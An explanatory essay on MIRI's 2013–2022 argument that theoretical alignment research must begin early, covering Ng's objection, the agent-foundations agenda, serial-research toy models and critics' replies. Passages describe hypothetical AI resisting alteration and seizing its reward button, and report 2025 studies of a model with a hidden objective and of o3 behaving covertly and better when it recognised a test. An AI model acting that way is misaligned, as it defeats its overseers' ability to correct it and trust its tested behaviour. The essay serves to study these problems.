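# Yudkowsky and MIRI's case that foundational alignment research must start early

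## What MIRI argued, and the view it was arguing against

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Between 2013 and 2022, a few researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that theoretical work on this problem had to begin long before anyone could build the systems it was meant for. They worried that part of the theory might take many years however many people worked on it, that ordinary AI research might not produce it, and that people would never agree on a sign that it was time to begin. They did not claim to know when those systems would arrive.

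### MIRI, its people and its terms

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it took its present name after its 2012 conference, and in 2013 it cut back on public outreach in favour of mathematical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it and worked there as a research fellow. Nate Soares became executive director in June 2015. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, wrote its research agenda with Soares and also worked on the logical problem of how an AI system could reason reliably about a successor smarter than itself.

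MIRI's effort was tiny. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, counted three people on the research team, with two more starting that summer. His appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. GiveWell (2015), in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, put the institute's annual budget at about $1 million. Soares compared the size of this effort with the billions of dollars and thousands of person-years then going into making AI more capable.

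Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human minds in practically every field, a definition MIRI took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. In a later version, they added that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human interests", because they did not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

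In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares argued that people have a general ability to solve problems, that machines could come to have far more of it, that such machines would shape the future, and that they would not be beneficial by default. His example for the last claim is a machine whose goal is to cure cancer. The shortest path it can find may involve kidnapping people for experiments, and it would have reason to resist anyone who tried to alter it, because that would slow the cure. A clever enough machine could work out that its makers never wanted this, but it would still act on the goal in its program. Soares was least sure that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, though he expected that it could.

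Foundational research is work on the concepts and theory needed to state a problem precisely, rather than on building or testing particular systems. MIRI called its own version "agent foundations", the study of idealised reasoning, decision-making and goals in AI agents.

### The view that it was too early

Prominent AI researchers thought all this premature. The best-known statement of that view comes from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and by 2015 worked at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that "I don't work on combating ...". He said that overcrowding and pollution might be serious problems on Mars in hundreds of years, if people had colonised it, but nobody could do anything productive about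 them now. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

Ng's reasons for thinking AGI distant were technical. Machine translation systems had by then processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human learning must work quite differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He told Fortune (2015) that supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to map an input to an output, was a very narrow form of learning, and that researchers had not yet found the right ideas for the other forms. He was still using the Mars comparison two years later, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), and was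 also complaining that talk of evil AI drew attention away from a more serious issue, the loss of jobs.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, took a milder view. According to a reader's notes on one of his talks, in the discussion thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he said that human-level AI was not near, that important issues would come up once it was near, and that until then people should discuss them but not act.

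Parts of Ng's reply did not address MIRI's argument. He spoke of machines becoming sentient or turning evil, and Soares's cancer machine is neither. But his remark about not knowing how to work on the problem productively is a real objection. A fair version of it is that AGI is at least decades away and nobody knows what it will look like, so anyone who designs safety measures for it today is guessing. On this view, researchers closer to AGI's arrival will know what they are dealing with and get more done per hour, while people today have nearer problems to work on.

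MIRI's researchers conceded much of this. They barely disagreed with Ng about dates. Soares expected human-equivalent AI "likely within a century", and MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* gives the range as 15 years or 150. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the revised edition of their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accepted that most of the work of aligning real systems could hardly begin without working designs. MIRI also admitted, in the blog post *When AI Accelerates AI* (2015), that starting earlier brings a larger risk of misdirected effort. The disagreement was therefore narrower than the Mars remark suggests. It was about whether the theoretical part of the problem can be worked on before anyone has a design, and whether it is safe to leave that part until later.

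### The three texts

MIRI published its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, on 23 December 2014. It surveys open problems for mathematicians and computer scientists, and Soares and Fallenstein organised it around three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to ensure the agent cooperates with its programmers while they correct their inevitable mistakes. Six supporting papers go into the details. In July 2016 MIRI added a note to the original announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), explaining that a Springer anthology planned for 2017 would carry the paper as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI changed the title to distinguish the agenda from a parallel one on machine learning systems that it was about to start.

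Soares wrote *MIRI's Approach*, dated 27 July 2015, for the summer fundraiser. In it, he defended MIRI's method to possible donors and other outsiders who might wonder why an institute worried about dangerous AI was working on abstract mathematics. He explained how MIRI chose its problems and why he expected solutions to be useful whatever design the first AGI had.

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) is a long polemic with no technical problems in it. He wrote it against people who proposed to start later. He reasoned that if AGI is too far away for useful work today, the plan must be to wait for some future event after which everyone will know it is time to start, but nobody had said what that event would be. On what people could do already, he only referred readers to the agenda and to two papers from 2016, one of them by a group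 of machine learning researchers including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah.

Soares and Fallenstein briefly answered the charge of prematurity in section 5.2 of the agenda, "Why Start Now?". They granted that superintelligent systems were "still firmly in the domain of futurism" and that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but argued that "failing to make preparations at all poses substantially larger risks". Because they had found unanswered foundational questions on which progress looked possible, they thought the responsible course was to begin as soon as possible. They closed by citing a 1994 warning from the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could credibly make them safe. Soares and Fallenstein feared instead that society would fail to reject unsafe agents because somebody would wrongly believe a system was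 aligned.

This falls short as an answer to Ng. Section 5.2 compares early work with no preparation at all, a position hardly anyone was defending. LeCun expected the issues to matter once human-level AI was near. The real alternative was to prepare later, with better information, and a person can agree with every sentence of section 5.2 and still prefer that. The first edition comes closer to the point. In a sentence that the revision omits, Soares and Fallenstein weighed an immediate start against trying "to come up with all the relevant theory at the last minute". They also attributed the reluctance to start to a cognitive bias, a fear of wasted effort, but this explains the reluctance more than it rebuts it.

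### The case as three premises

To show that later is too late, MIRI needed more than a comparison of risks. The missing pieces are scattered over a decade of its researchers' writing, and together they make an argument that none of the three texts sets out whole:

1. Designing a safe AGI has theoretical prerequisites, which ordinary AI research may not supply.
2. Some of that theory takes long serial work, meaning steps that must follow one another, so that extra people cannot shorten it beyond some point.
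3. No agreed signal will say when to start.

Therefore the work should start now.

The claim about prerequisites comes from the agenda and from *MIRI's Approach*. Soares and Fallenstein argued that designing an aligned smarter-than-human system requires theory "over and above what is required to design misaligned systems". If they are right, a field can reach AGI without needing that additional theory. They softened the claim slightly between editions. In 2014 they wrote that, where lives are at risk, it is crucial "that the theory come first". In the revision, they wrote that only "certain theoretical insights" have to come first.

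The claim about signals is the subject of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, but MIRI had made it earlier, in *When AI Accelerates AI* (August 2015). That post warned that if progress comes in jumps, highly capable AI may look about equally far off until shortly before someone invents it. It also contains a decent reply to the idea that later researchers will know more. If AI research speeds up towards the end and safety research speeds up less, later researchers will know more but will have little time between getting realistic designs to study and needing the safety work finished.

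Unlike the other claims, the claim about serial work hardly appears in the three main texts. The only hints are the lost sentence about the last minute, a remark in Soares's fundraising post that engineers probably can't bolt safety on at the last minute, and a line in *Why AI Safety?* about having little time to change research direction once the finish line is in sight. None of these amounts to saying that the work is hard to divide up. Yudkowsky did say so in a 2013 blog post, and Soares in another from 2022.

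That gap matters because the argument depends on comparing two lengths of time. S is the number of years that the unavoidable chain of theoretical steps takes, and W is the number of years of accepted warning before AGI. Waiting for the warning is safe only if W is at least as large as S. The claim about prerequisites implies that S is more than zero. The claim about serial work implies that S is large and that money cannot reduce it. The claim about signals implies that W is small, perhaps zero.

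The conclusion fails if any one of the premises is false, though for a different reason in each case. If safe design needs no special theory, or if ordinary AI research produces the theory along the way, then agent foundations has no particular urgency, and engineers can deal with safety as they build. There might still be reasons to start other kinds of safety work early. If the theory is necessary but can be divided among large numbers of people, it may be sensible to save the money until designs exist and then hire everyone at once, which would require only a short warning. And if a sign reliably came fifteen years ahead and the theory took ten years, people could wait for the sign and still finish in time. The claim about serial work is therefore more important to the argument than its few appearances suggest, because without it even quite a late alarm would be enough.

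Soares (2015) gave another reason for hurry in *MIRI Fundraiser*, where he wrote that he would very likely take $10 million that year over $20 million in five years. He argued that large funders might soon arrive, and that a group that grew before they did could still influence the direction of a young field. He may well have been right, but this argument does not belong in the list because it is about MIRI's opportunities. It would apply to almost any new discipline, and it gives no reason to think that theory done later would come too late.

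The three premises also don't answer Ng's strongest point, because all of them could be true while there is still nothing useful to do. The conclusion that research should start now needs a further assumption, that some of the necessary theory can be developed before anyone has an AGI design to study. MIRI's staff acknowledged this in *Why AI Safety?*, where they recommended early research "if we can find relevant research problems to study". Soares thought they had found some, and *MIRI's Approach* is mostly his attempt to explain how to recognize such problems.

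## The argument that theory must come before design

MIRI's case for theory begins with the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein argued that people who build something smarter than themselves cannot learn from tests alone that it is safe. Tests cover the situations the testers think of, and a powerful search may find a solution outside those situations.

Their example comes from *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), which describes an attempt to breed an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors. A genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidate designs and keeps the best, wired up each candidate in real hardware and scored its output. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying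 radio signals from nearby computers, which they picked up by using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The signals held steady for the two milliseconds that a measurement took, which was enough for a good score.

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares correctly pointed out that tests on a simulated board would have missed the radio, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception. But he mistakenly wrote that the algorithm avoided the board's built-in capacitors. The experimenters had set out to do without capacitors. He also omitted that their scoring rule gave credit for a strong output even if it was only noise, because in earlier trials without that credit nothing had begun to oscillate. The scoring rule was therefore partly responsible for the radio, and the experimenters discovered it through careful testing of the physical circuits with an oscilloscope.

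Extending this argument to superintelligence requires two more assumptions. One is that a system that understands its situation has reason to behave well while people can still switch it off, whatever its goals, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence. The other is that the first serious failure outside the test may be impossible to repair. If both hold, designers need a reason for confidence besides a good record. Soares and Fallenstein wanted them to know exactly what problem the system should solve, and why this particular system would solve it. People can try to state the problem before the system exists, although they can't yet explain why the system works. MIRI gave this answer to Ng's complaint that there was nothing productive to do yet.

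### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares asked what MIRI would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. From the answers, he kept problems that mathematicians could make progress on at once and that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve anyway. The problems also had to be unsafe to delegate to machines, since it makes little sense to ask an unreliable reasoner to design a reliable one. Soares and Fallenstein added that a solution should help people build aligned systems in particular. They left out program verification, though they thought it crucial, because plenty of people were already working on it.

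Six topics survived:

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** how to work out what would happen if an agent did something that it will not in fact do.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to assign probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that nobody has had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict one by one.
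- **Error tolerance:** how to build an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down.
- **Value specification:** how a system can learn what people want, and notice where its training examples leave that unclear.

MIRI called the first four "highly reliable agent design", and most of the later dispute was about them. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) counted this among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The criterion for choosing what to focus on was also rather loose. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that a good theory of decisions or of logical uncertainty might make all kinds of intelligent systems easier to build.

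### The diamond example

Soares asked his readers to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter and a simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, and the machine may take anything apart to get the carbon. He claimed that nobody knew how to write a program that would pursue this goal, even with that much computing power.

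The contrast is with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. That problem has a solution in principle, which is a method that would work given unlimited computing power. Suppose that the rewards come out of a box that nothing can break. The program lists every possible computer program up to some length and treats each one as a guess about how the box works. It throws out the guesses that disagree with what the box has done so far. A remaining guess *q* that is *L(q)* bits long gets the weight 2^(−*L(q)*), so that simple guesses count for more. The program then works out the reward *r(q, a)* that each guess predicts for each plan *a*, and carries out the plan with the highest total:

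V(a) = Σ 2^(−L(q)) × r(q, a), summed over all remaining guesses q.

Nobody could run this, but it is a complete recipe. It is roughly the idea behind AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000.

For diamonds, the program would have to replace *r(q, a)* with *D(q, a)*, the amount of diamond in the future that guess *q* predicts. Nobody can write *D*, because the recipe uses each guess only to predict what the system will observe next. Some part of a guess's workings may correspond to carbon, but nothing marks it as carbon, so the program can't look up how much diamond there is. Scoring the observations instead would reward a machine for showing itself pictures of diamonds. *D* would also have to keep picking out the same material if the system started with a physics of atoms and later discovered protons and electrons.

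A programmer could have a person press a reward button whenever the machine makes diamonds. But the button is a physical object that the machine can break, and the plan with the highest score may be to seize it.

In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of MIRI's essay, Kaj Sotala objected that the puzzle comes from assuming unlimited computing power. AIXI can assume one true model of the world, but a real system has to switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and it will build the detailed ones to serve goals it already holds in rougher terms. Sotala agreed that something must link the levels, but he thought anyone building AGI would have to solve that anyway, probably by experiment. In that case, the problem would not meet MIRI's own criterion of working on uncrowded problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, agreed with a comment that said only "+1".

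Sotala was at least half right, because large neural networks do learn concepts at several levels of detail without their designers having a theory of how to do it. Researchers can now find some of those concepts inside the networks. But nobody yet knows how to make a system's goals refer to one of those concepts and keep referring to it as the system learns.

### Does theory usually come first?

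Soares thought history supported his argument. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves do not follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. The tree is far too large to search in full, but practical programs grew out of the idea, and by Soares's count Deep Blue beat the world champion 46 years later. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before electronic computers existed. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability firm foundations after centuries of attempts to formalise it had run into paradoxes.

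These are good examples of useful theory, but Soares picked them because they succeeded, and he didn't count the theories that led nowhere. The Kolmogorov case is also some evidence against his argument, since gamblers and insurers had calculated odds usefully for centuries before Kolmogorov supplied the foundations. More importantly, MIRI feared that engineers would build something powerful without a theory and then be unable to make it safe. All three examples instead show theory helping people build things that work.

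The best example of practice coming before theory is in *MIRI's Approach*, where Soares noted that researchers were improving deep neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well. Soares and Fallenstein also conceded the general point, writing that "in many cases, application has preceded theory". Their demand that theory come first where lives are at risk is a claim about prudence, which a list of historical successes can do little to support.

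In the same LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay, Jacob Cannell objected that Soares had an old-fashioned computer scientist's taste for exact solutions. He thought modern AI was more like computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge a technique by trying it. Soares replied that he did not expect exact answers. He said that in the 1970s the builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, could also have decided that only messy special cases would ever work. Then Judea Pearl and others formalised reasoning with networks of probabilities, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced them almost everywhere.

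Cannell's account of that history has held up better. For safety, he proposed testing populations of childlike AGIs in simulated worlds, without letting them know the worlds were simulated, and breeding from the safest. Another commenter replied that a system may gain options as it becomes more capable, so its good behavior when it has few options is poor evidence of how it will behave later. Cannell thought a rich enough simulation could deal with this. But the simulation would have to include everything that matters about the real world, and the evolved radio suggests that its designers could miss something.

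### Working on the systems people already have

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the funder Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of highly reliable agent design. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for it. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about an advanced system if they have no account of what it is doing. But he could not find a case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system, and he noticed that the work had few strong supporters among AI researchers. He gave a mature version of it about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, or about 10 percent after allowing for other research that might do the same job.

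He preferred instead to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A harmful decision would then have to come from a chain of steps that people endorsed. This was a good guess about where the field was going. Developers now train chatbots on human writing and human ratings, but they also use tasks that a computer marks automatically, without anyone needing to approve the reasoning.

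Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test case because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought Bayesian probability was a better model of what he hoped for, since it helps engineers understand many different designs. He also denied that MIRI wanted software without bugs. He was worried about choices that look small early but are very hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

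Even Dewey wanted somebody to continue the work, since few others would do it if MIRI stopped. A commenter in the discussion thread *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted a similar defence from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who considered MIRI's research useful because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This is a decent reason to fund a small institute, but it is much weaker than the claim that safe design depends on the theory.

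Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with MIRI that work should start early but disagreed about what to work on. In November 2016 he argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, using known methods and no new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10 percent. Researchers already knew roughly what such AGI would look like, he argued, so they could start working on how to align it.

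He also answered people who would rather wait until the details of the design are known. Even in the worst case, where each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, researchers can work on the likeliest design, which has probability *p* of being the right one. Knowing the right design in advance would then make their work at most 1/*p* times as productive, so if *p* is one quarter, waiting makes it at most four times as productive. This is a better reply to Ng than anything in MIRI's agenda, and it doesn't depend on agent foundations. It does assume that the right design is among those researchers are already considering.

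MIRI's leading researchers doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI. Christiano thought nobody could be confident that it was impossible, because that would require ruling out every possible solution. Yudkowsky also doubted Christiano's proposal, in which people would work with copies of an AI system to train a more capable one. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he complained that whenever Christiano answered one objection, the answer seemed to make another difficulty worse, and that he could see no concrete version in which the whole scheme worked.

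Yudkowsky illustrated MIRI's view in a 2018 dialogue about rockets, set in a world where people have learned by trial and error to build aircraft and simple rockets but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, a mathematician, is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso doesn't see what this has to do with reaching the Moon and asks why she doesn't work on real craft. She answers that nobody yet knows where even an ideal rocket should point, and that the cannonball is the simplest case of what they don't understand. An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, uses the same comparison to distinguish steering a rocket to its destination from launching it safely and choosing where to land.

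The dialogue explains well why a sensible person might study a problem that nobody needs solved for its own sake. But as an argument it assumes the main point in dispute, because readers know that calculus works for rockets but don't know whether there is a similar theory for minds. Several people also commented that it never explains why Beth's colleagues couldn't launch some rockets and learn from the failures. That explanation has to come from the argument about testing.

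### What the agenda produced

MIRI's best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published in September 2016. It deals with logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it gives no guidance on how likely a claim is about, say, a distant digit of pi that nobody has calculated. Garrabrant and his colleagues wanted a method that assigns sensible probabilities to such claims and improves them over time.

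They described it as a market. Every day the method sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements, and a statement's price is its probability. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program slowly publishes proofs. The traders are all the programs that can choose their trades reasonably fast (in polynomial time). On a given day, a trader's holdings have a possible value under each assignment of true and false that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a method of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

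Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can do this. Their program simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and every day looks for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. Many results follow from this condition. For example, if some fast program can generate a series of provable statements, their prices approach 1 even before the proofs are found, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying the statements. If no fast program can predict certain digits of pi, the price of each possible value approaches one tenth.

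By MIRI's standards, this was a success. It turned a vague question into a precise one and answered it in principle. But the program is far too slow to be useful, and most of its guarantees concern its long-run behavior and give little information about any particular day. No AI developer is known to use it to train or check models. Soares had also set a benchmark of producing, by 2020, a version of AIXI that could reason about a world containing itself, and nobody did.

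Other researchers mostly took up the parts of the agenda outside highly reliable agent design. Dewey noted that a research centre at Berkeley was publishing on value specification and on systems that accept correction, and that Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had made aligning machines with human values a central theme of his work. MIRI hedged in 2016 with a second agenda, which assumed that AGI might arrive soon and look much like deep learning.

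### Can people align systems they don't understand?

Soares and Fallenstein warned that developers might reach superintelligence with "poorly understood heuristics". Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but they were right on the general point, since deep learning has produced systems that write software and prove new theorems, and their makers cannot fully explain how the systems do it. In a 2015 discussion of MIRI's essay, Soares asked what a programmer from the future would say about how an AGI models the world. He mentioned one answer that he plainly did not expect, though it is close to what a programmer would say today: "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

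Soares and Fallenstein thought it unlikely that people could align such systems, and MIRI still maintains that there are "deep technical obstacles" to directing AI that is smarter than people. Some experiments from 2025 count against the strongest version of this view. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using the model's training data and tools for examining its internal workings. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. So researchers can sometimes discover a network's objective without a general theory of ideal agents.

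In a less comforting experiment that year, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's model o3 to follow written rules against covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking instructions. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and behaved better when it did, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. MIRI's argument began from a more severe form of this problem with testing.

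These models were still weak enough for people to check much of their work, so neither result settles what will happen with systems that are smarter than their testers. Still, they make MIRI's claim that good behaviour in tests is not enough, and that designers need to understand the system, look stronger than it did in 2014. The claim that this understanding has to start from idealised agents looks weaker, because the most useful tools so far came from studying the internals of trained networks that did not exist when MIRI wrote its agenda.

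## The argument that conceptual research cannot be hurried later

MIRI thought that safe AGI design needs special theory, and that thousands of people might not finish this theory much sooner than a few dozen. If so, even a rich field could not count on waiting until AGI was close and then hiring thousands of people to work on it.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, made this argument while asking whether a slower economy would make people more likely to build friendly AI (FAI), his name at the time for aligned AI, before unfriendly AI. He thought it probably would. Growth brings more money and people to both, but friendly AI seemed to him "mathier and more insight-based", while people could cobble unfriendly AI together from many pieces and use computing power to make up for what they didn't understand. Extra researchers would therefore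 speed up the unsafe work more. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy, and he expected such attempts to have very small effects.

In the comments, Yudkowsky gave odds of 2:1 to 4:1 that building safe AI involves problems of insight that are harder to divide up than the work of building unsafe AI. He called this the main weak point of his case. His case also required that the goals of advanced AI decide the long-run future (5:1 to 10:1) and that economic growth affect AI research (10:1 or better). Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives a 50 to 66 percent chance that all three claims hold.

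Another commenter, Wei Dai, reached the same conclusion without relying on the claim about insight. He supposed that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while safe AI takes 2,000 units and gets one a year. In an economy that doesn't grow, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. Unsafe AI arrives first either way, but without growth there are about 65 more years in which something might change the proportion of work going to each. This is a reason to want more time, but not to think that a large late effort would fail.

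### Soares's toy model

Soares gave that reason in 2022, when he argued against people who defended work on AI capabilities by saying that it advanced alignment even more. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. Even if all four run in parallel, the whole job takes at least 25 years.

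Forty people are enough to finish the work in 25 years, with four doing the slow pieces that can't be divided and 36 doing the other 900 years of research. Adding a forty-first person wouldn't make it finish sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, there is a year to spare. If somebody brings AGI forward by two years, the work can't finish in time, even if that person makes up for it by doing all 900 years of the divisible research.

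Soares chose the 25-year figure only as an illustration. The table keeps his total of 1,000 person-years, including the 100 in slow pieces, and varies only the length of those pieces.

| Slow pieces | People needed to finish as early as possible | AGI in 26 years | AGI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 years | 20 | 24 years too late | 26 years too late |
| 4 of 25 years | 40 | 1 year to spare | 1 year too late |
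| 10 of 10 years | 100 | 16 years to spare | 14 years to spare |
| 20 of 5 years | 200 | 21 years to spare | 19 years to spare |

Losing two years turns success into failure only if the longest piece takes between 24 and 26 years. If it takes 50, the work was already too late, and if it takes ten, people could wait more than a decade before starting. Nobody knows the length, so the damage from losing two years is the probability that the length falls in that range. That could still matter a great deal if human survival is at stake, but it is less dramatic than the original example.

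The model also doesn't require a large early effort. Only four people have to start immediately, and the other 180 can wait until the last five years. Even if only one in ten of those who try the slow work makes progress, starting with forty people would be enough. This is a decent argument for having funded a small institute in 2014, but not for moving a whole field onto theory.

Soares's evidence for long pieces of research came from the history of science. He doubted that anyone could have developed general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without withdrawing for years to rework the basic concepts. He also thought that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that only a new generation, trained in those concepts but young enough to see past them, can replace them. If alignment needed three such rounds, finishing them in even 25 years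 would be fast.

The examples support a range of lengths for a piece of research. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to develop his first idea about gravity into the finished theory, and eight-year pieces would fit into the toy model with plenty of time left over. The argument about generations implies much longer times but is harder to test. Older scientists may have held on to bad concepts because nothing forced them to hurry.

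Soares did not think all alignment research was like this. He expected work close to the behaviour of existing systems to divide up well, and his clearest example was a large number of people using good tools to study what an artificial mind is thinking. Research of roughly this kind has produced the most useful results so far, but Soares doubted it would be enough.

### Researchers who go their own way

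In a second post that year, Soares said that alignment researchers "don't seem to me to 'stack'". He meant that four times as many highly skilled researchers would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. Each person with real vision who arrived set off in a new direction. Christiano's programme did not speed up Yudkowsky's, and neither gained much from the arrival of two other theorists, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. Soares guessed that good colleagues and support could make one of these people about twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get such researchers to lead work in the same direction, and all had failed.

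In another simple model, he supposed that every researcher's approach would take 30 years to succeed, so adding researchers could never produce an answer sooner than 30 years after the first one started. He admitted that real approaches vary in length, and commenters thought this mattered more than he allowed. If some approaches are short, trying more of them raises the chance of including a short one. For instance, if each approach has an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding before the deadline, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty will succeed in time.

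This is a good reply, but it works only if the approaches are independent and at least one can be finished before AGI arrives. Twenty people who share the same mistake are not much better than one. If every approach takes at least 30 years and AGI is 20 years away, even twenty attempts have no chance of finishing in time.

A commenter on the 2013 post pointed out that science has institutions, such as peer review, that make naturally sequential work easier to divide among people, and that mathematicians have explored new areas quickly as a result. Such institutions help people build on each other's results without redoing them, but they probably help less at the stage Soares cared about, when nobody yet has the right concept to share.

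### What early work costs

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best account of the reasons to wait in a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger or the wrong approach, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it much easier. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

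He also listed reasons to act early. Changing direction, improving one's own abilities and recruiting people all bring benefits for longer if done sooner. He thought recruiting and similar work might be worth ten times as much if done early. He was least certain of his last reason, the "serial depth" of some research. He accepted that people should not save all the research for the final year, but the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. Experts surveyed at the time gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 25 to 35 years.

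Ord's discount and Soares's deadline fit into one comparison. Let *q* be the chance that a piece of research is on the right problem, and *f* the chance that it finishes in time if it is. Starting now is better if

q(now) × f(now) > q(later) × f(later).

Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the research takes either 25 years or ten, but nobody knows which. It can start now or in ten years, and research started now is a tenth as likely to be on the right problem. An early start leaves enough time in both cases, while a late start leaves enough only if the research takes ten years, in which case it is ten times as likely to succeed. Starting now is therefore better only if the chance that the research takes 25 years is above 90 percent.

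A smaller discount greatly lowers the confidence required. If early research is half as likely as later research to be on the right problem, it is enough to be 50 percent sure that the theory would take decades. With the fourfold limit from Christiano's example of working on the likeliest design, the figure is 75 percent. Few people had grounds for being 90 percent sure, so the serial argument fails this comparison with Ord's discount. But a field can start some people now and more later, and the early group may find out which problems are the wrong ones. Ord himself allowed for early research that helps people choose a direction or makes the subject respectable.

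### Christiano and Hanson

Christiano disputed the argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He broke it into five claims, among them that AI would arrive quite soon, that safety would depend mainly on a theory of stable goals, and that the main difficulty of that theory was its serial depth. He gave none of them more than even odds, and all five together less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make a true claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and ignoring the other ways it could come true. Yudkowsky was right that this can happen, and some of Christiano's steps do overlap. But the argument does assume that safety depends on one particular theory, and Christiano was right to treat that assumption separately.

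He also asked what would happen if a million extra skilled workers appeared for one year and then left. They would concentrate more of the safety work in that year only if people were already doing much of it, which he doubted. He found it strange to think that adding people to a dam project makes it less likely that anyone will understand the dam before it is finished.

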